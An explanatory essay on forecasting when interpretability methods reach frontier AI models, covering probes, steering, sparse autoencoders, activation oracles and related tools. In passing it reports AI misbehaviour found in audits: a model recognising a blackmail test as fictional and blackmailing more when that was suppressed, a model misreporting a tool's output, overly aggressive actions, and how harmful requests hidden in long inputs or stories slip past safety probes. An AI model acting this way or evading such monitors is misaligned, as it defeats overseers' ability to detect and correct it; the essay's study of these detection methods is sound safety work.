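# Forecasting when new interpretability methods will work on frontier AI models, from the delays of earlier methods

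## What it means for an interpretability method to be ready

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The networks behind today's chatbots learn their behaviour from data. Their developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers have therefore built tools for reading a network's internal numbers, altering them, and tracing how they affect one another. They often try a new tool on a small network first. Some tools were used on the largest models almost at once, others only after years, and some have not been used on them yet. This history can help forecast when the newest tools will work on the strongest models, but such a forecast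 first needs a definition of "work".

### Reading an activation and changing it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers that its layers update in turn. These numbers, and any others the network computes while processing an input, are called activations. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than the token itself. At the last layer, a fixed grid of weights called the unembedding matrix converts the list into a score for every possible next token.

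In one example from *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic researchers gave the company's Claude model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it when they read the activations partway through the model's layers. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6.

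The tool they used is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) set out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For an activation h at some layer, the lens computes

softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here J is a matrix that shows how a small change to the activations at that layer affects the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones, averaged over a thousand sample texts. W is the unembedding matrix, "norm" rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Each word also has a direction in the space of activations. To swap two words, the researchers measure how far the activation extends along each word's direction, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

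The swap changed the answer from 8 to 6, so the later layers must have been using the pattern. Reading the pattern alone would not have shown this, because a readable pattern may still be a by-product, like a scoreboard that tracks a game without affecting it (the comparison is Anthropic's).

### The main methods

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one property from a model's activations. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a network with three neurons. Averaging its activations over many texts about cats might give something like [0.8, 0, 0.35], and activations close to that direction are then treated as a sign of cats. A probe needs labelled examples of a property that researchers already thought to look for, and it can succeed by using information that the model itself never uses.

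To change a model's behaviour, researchers can use such directions as steering vectors, adding them to the model's activations while it runs. Anthropic used a closely related technique to make "Golden Gate Claude", which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). The company amplified an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

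The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation, as though it came from the last layer. This is the formula above without J, so it assumes that every layer encodes information in the same coordinates.

With activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of inserting activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is". If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the patched component carries part of what distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment shows nothing about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

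Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things; networks appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the first network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary and then reconstruct the activations from those features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei suspects that even a small model holds a billion or more concepts.

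A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that carry out an identifiable computation. An attribution graph maps which learned features influenced which others in producing one output. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the graph links a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, and links "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a given training example had more or less weight. Researchers have used them on language models to predict where generalisation will fail, for instance when a test reverses the order of certain phrases.

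### Why methods start on small networks

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now. A method is at toy scale when researchers have demonstrated it only on networks far smaller or simpler than the frontier models of the time.

The most obvious reason to start with small models is that they take less compute. Patching each component requires a separate run of the model, and a large model has many components. Researchers also have to train a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer they want to cover, and the autoencoder typically has more parameters than the layer itself.

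Small networks also let researchers test a method against a known answer. Researchers can set the weights by hand, or compile a short program into them, and then check whether the method recovers the program. Sharkey and colleagues cite an automated circuit-finding tool that its makers tested on a model with a known algorithm. Nobody has a known answer like this for a frontier model. The companies that own the strongest models also mostly keep the weights to themselves, and outsiders cannot see the activations without the weights.

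An interpretability method can run into several problems when it is scaled up to larger models. Some substitutes for patching need less compute, but they use gradients, which give only a first-order approximation of the effect of changing a component, and it remains unclear how good that approximation is. Human labour is a harder limit for circuits. After finding the components that matter for a task, a researcher guesses what each one does, tests the guess with an experiment, and repeats the process until the explanation holds. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found a small number of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions.

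A method's assumptions can also fail. The logit lens produces unreadable output in earlier layers, where, as Gurnee and colleagues note, the coordinates differ from those of the last layer. Early successes in circuit research came on tasks that researchers had picked because they were easy to define and study, and attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. A demonstration at toy scale is therefore weaker evidence about the difficulty ahead than it seems, since the choice of network and the choice of task both make the method look better than it is.

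### Three senses of "ready"

In the weakest sense, a method is ready when somebody can run it on a frontier model. The Jacobian lens easily meets this standard. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, estimates that ten prompts of 128 tokens are enough to build a working version. This would require ten backward passes (gradient computations) for each number in an activation. For a model with 10,000 numbers per activation, the total is 100,000 passes over 12.8 million tokens, which a large laboratory can run.

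A method isn't ready just because it runs on a frontier model. Researchers built a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 on the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of its real activations. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so the autoencoder had missed much of the information GPT-4 was using.

By a more demanding standard, a method is ready when it shows auditors, the people who examine a model for hidden or dangerous tendencies, something that behavioural tests do not. A possible example comes from an Anthropic test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, so it passed on behaviour. But before it had written anything, the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" among its activations. When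 the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the blackmail rate rose from zero to 7 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten. Nanda is wary of this result because suppressing a word's pattern also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what it writes affects what it does next. Nanda still expects some real effect, and even without the suppression result, the lens readings gave the auditors a reason to doubt that the model's good behaviour in the test showed it was safe.

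Single cases like this one do not show how often a method helps. Researchers test this with auditing games, described in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), in which they train a hidden quirk into a model and measure how much a tool improves an investigator's chances of finding it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models, covering 14 hidden behaviours. For *Pando* (2026), researchers trained language models to follow secret decision rules and then tried to predict the models' answers. When a model explained its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any internal method. When the explanation was absent or false, the best gradient-based method raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing helped little. Planted quirks are an imperfect stand-in for faults that arise by themselves, and *AuditBench* found that results on models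 trained in one way often fail to carry over to models trained in another.

In the strictest sense, a method is ready when it is reliable enough for people to act on its output without confirming it by other means. How reliable it must be depends on the action. An investigator looking for leads can tolerate false alarms, but a company that screens a million harmless conversations with a detector that errs on 1 per cent of them gets 10,000 false alarms. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to be useful for generating hypotheses, but also expects many false positives and does not expect it to flag everything important, adding that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar."

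Acting on a correct reading can also backfire. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic investigated overly aggressive actions by its Claude Mythos Preview model and found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been helping to restrain it.

### Who needs the forecast

A funder deciding whether to back a toy-scale method wants to know if it will reach frontier models in time to make a difference. Research teams face the same question when choosing what to work on, and two of the largest have moved towards work that could be useful sooner. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities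 update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to matter for safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. If toy-scale methods typically take five years to reach frontier models, a team planning 6 to 18 months ahead should leave them to others.

A laboratory planning an audit needs to know which methods will be informative by the model's release date, so that it can assign staff and build the software. This has become more urgent because auditors have relied heavily on models' written reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

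A regulator risks requiring a test that does not yet work. In 2025, Amodei argued against mandating internal examinations of models, saying that nobody knew what such a law should ask companies to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose whatever testing they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) adds the practical objection that internal evidence requires access inside the laboratory, so an outside audit based on it would depend on the audited company's cooperation. The FRONTIER Act, which went before the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, has "Independent Evaluation" in its full name (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). Whoever writes rules for such evaluations must still decide whether to demand internal evidence now, later, or only once a method has proved reliable.

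### Starting from similar cases

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a school curriculum on decision-making that took his team eight years to write, though the members had guessed about two. One of them, a curriculum expert, made much the same guess and then thought back over comparable teams. About 40 per cent of those teams had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

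The guess of two years was an inside view, an estimate based on the project's own plan and its progress so far. The expert's recollection supplied an outside view, an estimate based instead on how similar projects turned out. Those similar projects are the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome among them is its base rate. Reference-class forecasting starts with the base rate and then adjusts it for how the present case differs. The teams that never finished should be counted too, because leaving them out would make the wait look shorter than it was.

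A forecaster can estimate a new interpretability method's chances from the record of earlier methods. If six of ten earlier methods ran on a frontier model within three years of publication (these numbers are invented), the base rate is 60 per cent. The forecaster might lower that to 45 per cent for a method that needs weeks of expert labour for every result, or raise it for one that needs as little labour and compute as a linear probe. The size of each adjustment is a judgement, and so is the choice of which earlier methods count as similar. Critics can reasonably dispute that choice, but the procedure at least makes both judgements explicit.

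Amodei made an inside-view forecast in 2025. Based on recent progress with circuits, he bet that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The same essay gives Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The two dates are compatible because the earlier one is a goal rather than a prediction, and detecting most problems is a lower standard than diagnosing very advanced systems. Nobody can check either date against the record of earlier methods, or score it once it arrives, until somebody specifies what would count as success and on which models.

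## Fixing the start date, the end date and the frontier

Medical researchers have tried to measure the similar delay between a discovery and its use on patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on this delay and found few that were comparable, because researchers had measured different things at different points in time. According to *How long does biomedical research take?*, three teams that each arrived at 17 years had measured different, though overlapping, parts of the process, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

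Two people measuring the lag for the same interpretability method will get the same number only if they agree on which event starts the lag, which event ends it, and which models count as frontier.

### What starts the clock

Influence functions have several plausible start dates, decades apart. They estimate a training example's effect without the expense of retraining. For a model trained on n examples, removing example z changes the loss (the error score) on a test example t by about

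(1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients ∇L(t) and ∇L(z) measure how the loss on each example responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. For a model with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so inverting it directly is infeasible.

The formula for influence functions comes from statistics, but researchers trace it to different years. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, credit Hampel (1974), as do Sharkey and colleagues. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, cite Cook and Weisberg (1980) instead.

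Koh and Liang brought the method to neural networks. They avoided building H by using only its products with vectors, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. The theory also assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have, so Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They removed training examples, retrained the network, compared the real changes with the estimates, and found that the estimates were still useful.

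By May 2020, researchers had applied the method to language models. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested it on BERT-Base, a small model they had trained further to judge the sentiment of a text. When they removed the tenth of the training examples that most supported the model's predictions and retrained it, its confidence fell by 6 per cent on average, compared with 1.7 per cent when they removed a random tenth. In August 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters.

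| Candidate start | What happened | Time to August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Hampel's work in statistics | about 49 years |
| March 2017 | Koh and Liang use it on neural networks | 6 years 5 months |
| May 2020 | Han and colleagues use it on a language model | 3 years 3 months |

March 2017 is the best start date for forecasting. A forecaster with a toy-scale method wants to know how long such methods take to get from a small network to a frontier model, and for most of the 49 years there was no large network to try this one on. Starting in 2020 would make the delay too short, because it leaves out three years in which the method already worked on neural networks. A method that works only on small image classifiers today may face the same wait.

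The full 6 years and 5 months counts as delay, even though large language models did not exist in 2017, because the method could have been tried on that year's frontier models without waiting for GPT-4.

A method should keep its original start date when only the way of computing it changes, because finding a calculation that needs less compute is often what takes the time. Grosse and colleagues, for example, approximated H⁻¹ differently from Koh and Liang but computed the same kind of estimate from the same inputs, so their work should count as the same method. A tool that needs different inputs or produces a different kind of output should get its own start date.

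### What stops it

The research lag ends on the date of the first paper to apply the method to a frontier model, even if the application is incomplete or its results are imperfect. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts, even though it trained sparse autoencoders on only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and their reconstructions left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. The paper is dated 21 May 2024, but a copy was not posted to a preprint server until May 2026, so using the server's date would add two years to the lag.

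The audit lag ends when a developer first uses the method in a safety assessment of a model it is about to release. The usual evidence is a system card, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, describes a test in which auditors rigged a tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which made the auditors wonder whether Claude meant to deceive. They drew an attribution graph, which indicated that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and had fallen back on that earlier result. The graph changed the auditors' explanation of the behaviour before Anthropic released the model.

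One system card can't show that a use was the first, so the earlier cards need checking too. Somebody who looked only at Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 would date "feature activation monitoring" at least one model too late, because the contents list of the card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, already includes it. Anthropic's cards make a usable series, since the company said in October 2026 that all its recent ones featured evidence from interpretability. A developer that publishes less could have passed the same milestone earlier without anyone outside knowing, so in practice the audit lag measures the time until disclosed use.

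The production lag runs to the method's first routine use on a model while it serves users. Evidence of this use is the hardest to find, because it may be a remark in a document about something else. In the acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for instance, the researchers thank colleagues at Google for adding probes to production deployments of Gemini, but don't say there when this happened. The passage therefore supports only "by January 2026", so any lag calculated from it is an upper limit.

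A method's lag can differ greatly between the three milestones. Linear probes, for example, reached production years after researchers first used them on large models, so forecasters have to say which milestone they are predicting.

### Which models count as frontier

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, has published two definitions of a frontier model. In its guide to the database's fields, a model is frontier if it was in the top five by training compute when it came out. The overview page of its *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses the top ten instead.

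Either number would work if everyone used the same one. The bigger problem is that Epoch has a compute figure for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38 per cent, and developers often don't publish such details. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, withheld even the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. Epoch also judges whether a model is frontier at its release, which suits a history of model-building but would mean that a 2023 flagship always counts as frontier.

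For lags, it is better to rank models by capability on the date of the result. A model counts as frontier if it is then among the five most capable that are publicly known, according to a public ranking chosen in advance. For dates too early for such a ranking, Epoch's top five by compute can stand in. Five is an arbitrary number, and some cases will fall just outside it, so the rule also needs a borderline class with two kinds of member:

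- smaller models that a developer offers alongside a top-five model of its own
- models that have dropped out of the top five within the past year

Each lag then has a strict version, which ignores borderline models, and a loose version, which accepts them.

Claude 3 Sonnet shows why the borderline class is needed. Anthropic released it on 4 March 2024, and Templeton and colleagues published their results on that same production model 11 weeks later. But Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized model, and the researchers used the larger Claude 3 Opus to grade how well their feature descriptions fitted the text. The loose research lag for sparse autoencoders can therefore end in May 2024, while the strict lag cannot end until there are results on a stronger model. Lighter production models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku are borderline for the same reason.

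Outside researchers can run almost any method on large open-weight models because anyone can download the weights, but such a model may not count as frontier. One example is Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in July 2023. Meta said that its chat versions beat other open models on most benchmarks and "may be a suitable substitute" for closed ones, which is a weaker claim than matching the best models. Epoch's sample entry for the model leaves the frontier field blank. Llama 2 fails both versions of the rule because neither it nor a sibling model was in the top five. A result on such a model is still worth recording alongside the lag. If a method worked on a 70-billion-parameter model long before anyone ran it on a frontier model, the delay probably had more to do with access than with size.

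An older flagship such as GPT-4 has passed through all three classes. It became borderline when it left the top five, and failed a year later. The one-year grace period gives teams time to run and write up their experiments, so that they don't miss the milestone because a competitor released a model the month before.

New models can also be hard to classify. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview called it the company's most capable frontier model to date. The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 said that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Opus 4.8 could still have counted as a frontier model under the rule, which requires a model to be among the five best in the world.

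Under this rule, the end date for influence functions is also disputed. Grosse and colleagues describe their models as "far smaller than the current state-of-the-art", so August 2023 doesn't count as the end date. Unless a later paper reaches the milestone, influence functions are a censored case, meaning that the method has not yet reached it and only a minimum lag is known. That minimum would be 117 months, counting from March 2017 to December 2026.

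### When use comes before publication

A method's publication date records when outsiders could learn about it, but its developer may have been using it earlier. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool for translating activations into text on 7 May 2026. The company had already used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February, so the audit lag is minus three months. The research lag is zero because *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) described both the method and its results on Anthropic's leading models.

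A shared name can also lead to the wrong start date. In the February card, Anthropic referred to "activation oracles" and left the details of their training to "forthcoming work". The May paper covers the same cases, including the 491 answer, under a new name, so it almost certainly describes the same tool. Karvonen and colleagues had published a different method called an activation oracle in December 2025. Theirs answered a researcher's questions about an activation, while Anthropic's wrote a free-form description without being given a question. Matching by name would put the start date in December and give an audit lag of plus two months. But the inputs and outputs differ, so these are two methods, and the correct lag is minus three months, counted from the May paper.

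Secrecy can distort a lag in either direction. If a laboratory invents a method and delays publishing it, the recorded start date is too late and the lag looks too short. The lag looks too long when a laboratory applies another group's published method to its best model without disclosing it, because the recorded end date is then too late. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Zero and negative lags can also mislead a forecaster, even when the dates are right. A method that first appears publicly on a frontier model was never, as far as outsiders could see, a toy-scale method, so its lag is little help in predicting how long a method visibly stuck at toy scale will take. Adding many such cases to the reference class would pull the typical lag towards zero and make forecasts for toy-scale methods too optimistic.

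### The coding rule

1. Start the clock in the month when anyone first published results from the method on a neural network of any kind. Match methods by their inputs and outputs, whatever their names.
2. Stop it separately for research, audit and production, at the earliest public evidence of each. If the evidence shows only that something had happened "by" a date, mark the lag as an upper limit.
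3. Take dates from the earliest public version of a document and count in whole months. If only the year is known, use 1 July, as Epoch does, and accept an error of up to six months.
4. Judge frontier status on the date of the result, or on the release date for an audit. Give both the strict and the loose lag where they differ.
5. If a method has not reached a milestone, record the months so far and mark the case as censored.
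6. Record negative lags as they are, but treat them as zero in any calculation that needs a waiting time. Flag every method that was already on a frontier model when first published, and run the calculation with and without the flagged cases.

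## Methods that reached large models almost at once

### Linear probes

Linear probes moved from a small network to large ones within a single paper. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out to measure how well each layer of an image classifier separates the classes that the network has to tell apart. For the activations h at a given layer, they trained the probe

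softmax(W h + b)

to predict the image's label. W and b belong to the probe, and training it leaves the network unchanged, so Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. A probe this simple has no local minima in which its training could get stuck, so a high error reflects the layer and not a failed training run.

"Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" first tests a four-layer network that reads handwritten digits, then Inception v3 and ResNet-50, two popular classifiers for the ImageNet collection of photographs. On ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99 per cent of the validation images. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31 per cent near the end of the network.

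The larger networks required one adjustment, reducing the number of inputs to the probes. The first layers of Inception v3 produce a few million activations per image, and a probe on all of them takes up several gigabytes, more than the network's own weights. Alain and Bengio gave those probes a fixed random subset of the activations. For ResNet-50, they reduced each channel to a single number per image.

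The research lag is therefore close to zero, but only in the loose version of the lag, because ResNet-50 was smaller than the 152-layer network in the same family and so was at best a borderline large model. The paper's current text also cites work from 2017, so some of the experiments may be later than October 2016.

Probes took far longer to reach production. For years researchers used them mainly to find out what a network encodes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* credits Zou and colleagues (2023) with turning them into safety monitors for language models, and in 2025 other teams built probes to detect high-stakes conversations and deception. By January 2026, Google was using probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks in its user-facing Gemini models. Counted from October 2016, the production lag is at most nine years and three months.

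Much of that wait occurred because nobody in 2016 had a chatbot to protect from misuse. But the Google team also found that the standard probe designs failed on real traffic, especially on long inputs.

### Why probes failed on long inputs

A probe scores each token, and a monitor has to combine the scores into one decision. The standard linear probe averages them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each token of a harmful request scores 10, each harmless token scores −1, and the monitor flags any prompt with an average above zero. A prompt with 50 harmful and 50 harmless tokens averages 4.5, so it is flagged. If an attacker hides the same 50 harmful tokens among 899,950 tokens of ordinary code, the average drops to about −0.999 and the monitor misses the request.

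Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, so this is a practical risk. The Google team tested for it by inserting harmful requests at the start, at the end or near the end of very large codebases. The table shows some of the results. The weighted error combines nine kinds of test and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Weighted error |
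|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the input | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The weights must add up to one across the whole input, so many harmless tokens can outweigh a few harmful ones. Taking the highest value of a moving average of the token scores avoids this problem, because harmless text elsewhere cannot lower the maximum. But a longer text has more harmless passages that might score high, so false alarms rise.

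Google's researchers selected a design that combines the two ideas. It slides a window of ten tokens along the input, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result. They trained it only on short inputs. Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, generated about 2,500 further designs. The best also relied on maxima and had a weighted error of 2.53 per cent.

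Probes are cheap to run because they read activations that Gemini has already computed. The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to classify the same input, with comparable accuracy. Google's researchers also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and inputs that score between two thresholds go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One such cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, and sending 8 per cent of inputs to Flash was enough to beat either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide, so the ranking among the best systems is uncertain, but noise can't explain a saving this large.

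Google deployed probes that miss many attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of them, while Gemini Flash missed 21 per cent. The probe was still good enough to serve as a first filter that takes little compute, alongside several other defences. A forecaster who expects developers to wait for a reliable method before using it in production will therefore tend to predict its use too late.

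### Steering vectors

Steering changes an activation h to

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Subramani, Suresh and Peters published an early version for language models in May 2022. They searched for vectors that would make a small GPT-2 model produce a chosen sentence. In 2023, Turner and colleagues replaced the search with a subtraction: they took the activations for the word "Love", subtracted those for "Hate", and added the difference to a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. That December, Panickssery and colleagues averaged such differences over many pairs of prompts and steered Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 was already on the market, so this was still toy scale.

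Steering reached a laboratory's commercial model in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues amplified features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They got their steering directions from a sparse autoencoder instead of a pair of prompts, but they changed the activations in the same way and for the same purpose, so under the coding rule this is the same method. The loose research lag is 24 months.

The strict lag is longer. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes steering the model during its safety assessment. The auditors suppressed directions that represent being under evaluation, to see whether the model would behave worse if it no longer represented its situation as a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. If no earlier case is found on a model of that rank, the strict research lag and the audit lag are both 40 months.

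Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the procedure that Anthropic used on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The auditors wrote one prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matching prompt that did not. They took the difference between the two prompts' activations at every layer and scaled the resulting vector so that a strength of 1 equalled the average size of an activation in the middle of the model. A strength of 0.1 in either direction generally left the model's writing coherent. On all six evaluations the researchers tried, adding the vector increased the internal signs that the model suspected a test, and subtracting it reduced them. This held even on multiple-choice exams where the model never mentioned being tested.

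The delay for steering is therefore not near zero when the target is a laboratory's flagship model. The method itself is unlikely to explain the delay, since adding a vector takes almost no computation at any model size. Choosing the steering strength takes more work, but days rather than years. In one auditing tool that uses steering, researchers tuned the strength over about 100 trial outputs and got the best results close to the point where the output became incoherent. Outsiders had no access to the activations of the strongest models, and the laboratories had less reason to steer for evaluation awareness before their models began to recognise tests.

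### Activation oracles

A probe answers one question, which its makers chose in advance. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers any question about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one from a copy of the model under study. They ran the original on a text and recorded some of its activations. They then gave the copy a prompt containing the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive. After the copy's second layer, they added one recorded activation v at each placeholder:

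h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the copy's own activation at that point and ‖h‖ is its length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from any source have the same strength.

The copy needs training to make good use of this input. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples. In each, the copy had to describe the instructions at the start of another conversation, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or guess the words just before or after the recorded activations. The guessing task needs no human labels, so it can use any text.

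Researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models played a game in which they hinted at a word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method, although they had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret. The oracles matched or beat every rival method on three of four auditing tasks.

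A score of 21 per cent also means the oracle was wrong about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues note that it often guesses, and that its training did not teach it to express doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle confidently gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a model that had avoided answering a question on electronic locks.

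An oracle might answer correctly by reconstructing the original text from the activations and reading the answer from it, without detecting anything about the model's own processing. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained facts about invented people into a model and then recorded its activations on a prompt that contained only a name, so that a correct answer about the person's favourite food could not have come from the text. The oracles for open models answered about 14 per cent of such questions correctly, up from 5 per cent without training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent.

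Six months later, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still listed text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. It also found faults in the standard training recipe's conversational dataset and word-guessing task. Its remedies include a better dataset, activations from several layers at once and a stronger injection, but it predicts that the largest gains will come from a better unsupervised task, which nobody has found yet.

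### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle learns from questions whose answers the researchers already know. A natural language autoencoder needs no answers, because it checks its descriptions by turning them back into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two copies of the model under study, which they call the verbaliser and the reconstructor. Each round of training has four steps:

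1. Record an activation h from a layer in the middle or later part of the model.
2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a word, and let the verbaliser write a description z.
3. Give the reconstructor only z, and let it estimate the activation.
4. Measure the squared distance between h and the estimate. Adjust the reconstructor to shrink it, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that make it small.

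The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

Guessing the mean every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This scheme does not require the descriptions to be readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In early runs, some descriptions drifted into garbled text while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the plain meaning of the words.

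During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped explain why early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Its descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the message pointed to it. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A question-answering tool would have been little help at the start, because nobody knew to ask about the user's native language.

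Researchers can also use the descriptions to change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet that began with a man grabbing a carrot, and at the end of the first line the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two activations as a steering vector. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" in many samples, but the steering succeeded only about half the time and some endings were odd.

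The verbaliser's main weakness is confabulation, or stating things that are not true. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the source texts and found that general themes were right more often than names, quotations and other specifics. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, so more training of the same kind may not reduce it.

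Claims about a model's beliefs are harder to check, because there is no source text to compare them with. The verbaliser is a capable language model and might infer something that the activation does not contain. The researchers therefore treated its descriptions as leads and confirmed them by other means. Running the verbaliser on every token of a long transcript also takes too much compute.

### The Jacobian lens

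The Jacobian lens also turns activations into words, but without training a second model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computed the lens's matrix J, introduced earlier, as an average across a thousand texts.

A matrix from a single text would mix the words that an activation generally inclines the model to say with the particular use of that activation in that text. Averaging over texts keeps the general tendency. The tuned lens, an older tool, also fits a matrix for each layer, but to predict the model's eventual output. On problems with a hidden intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step.

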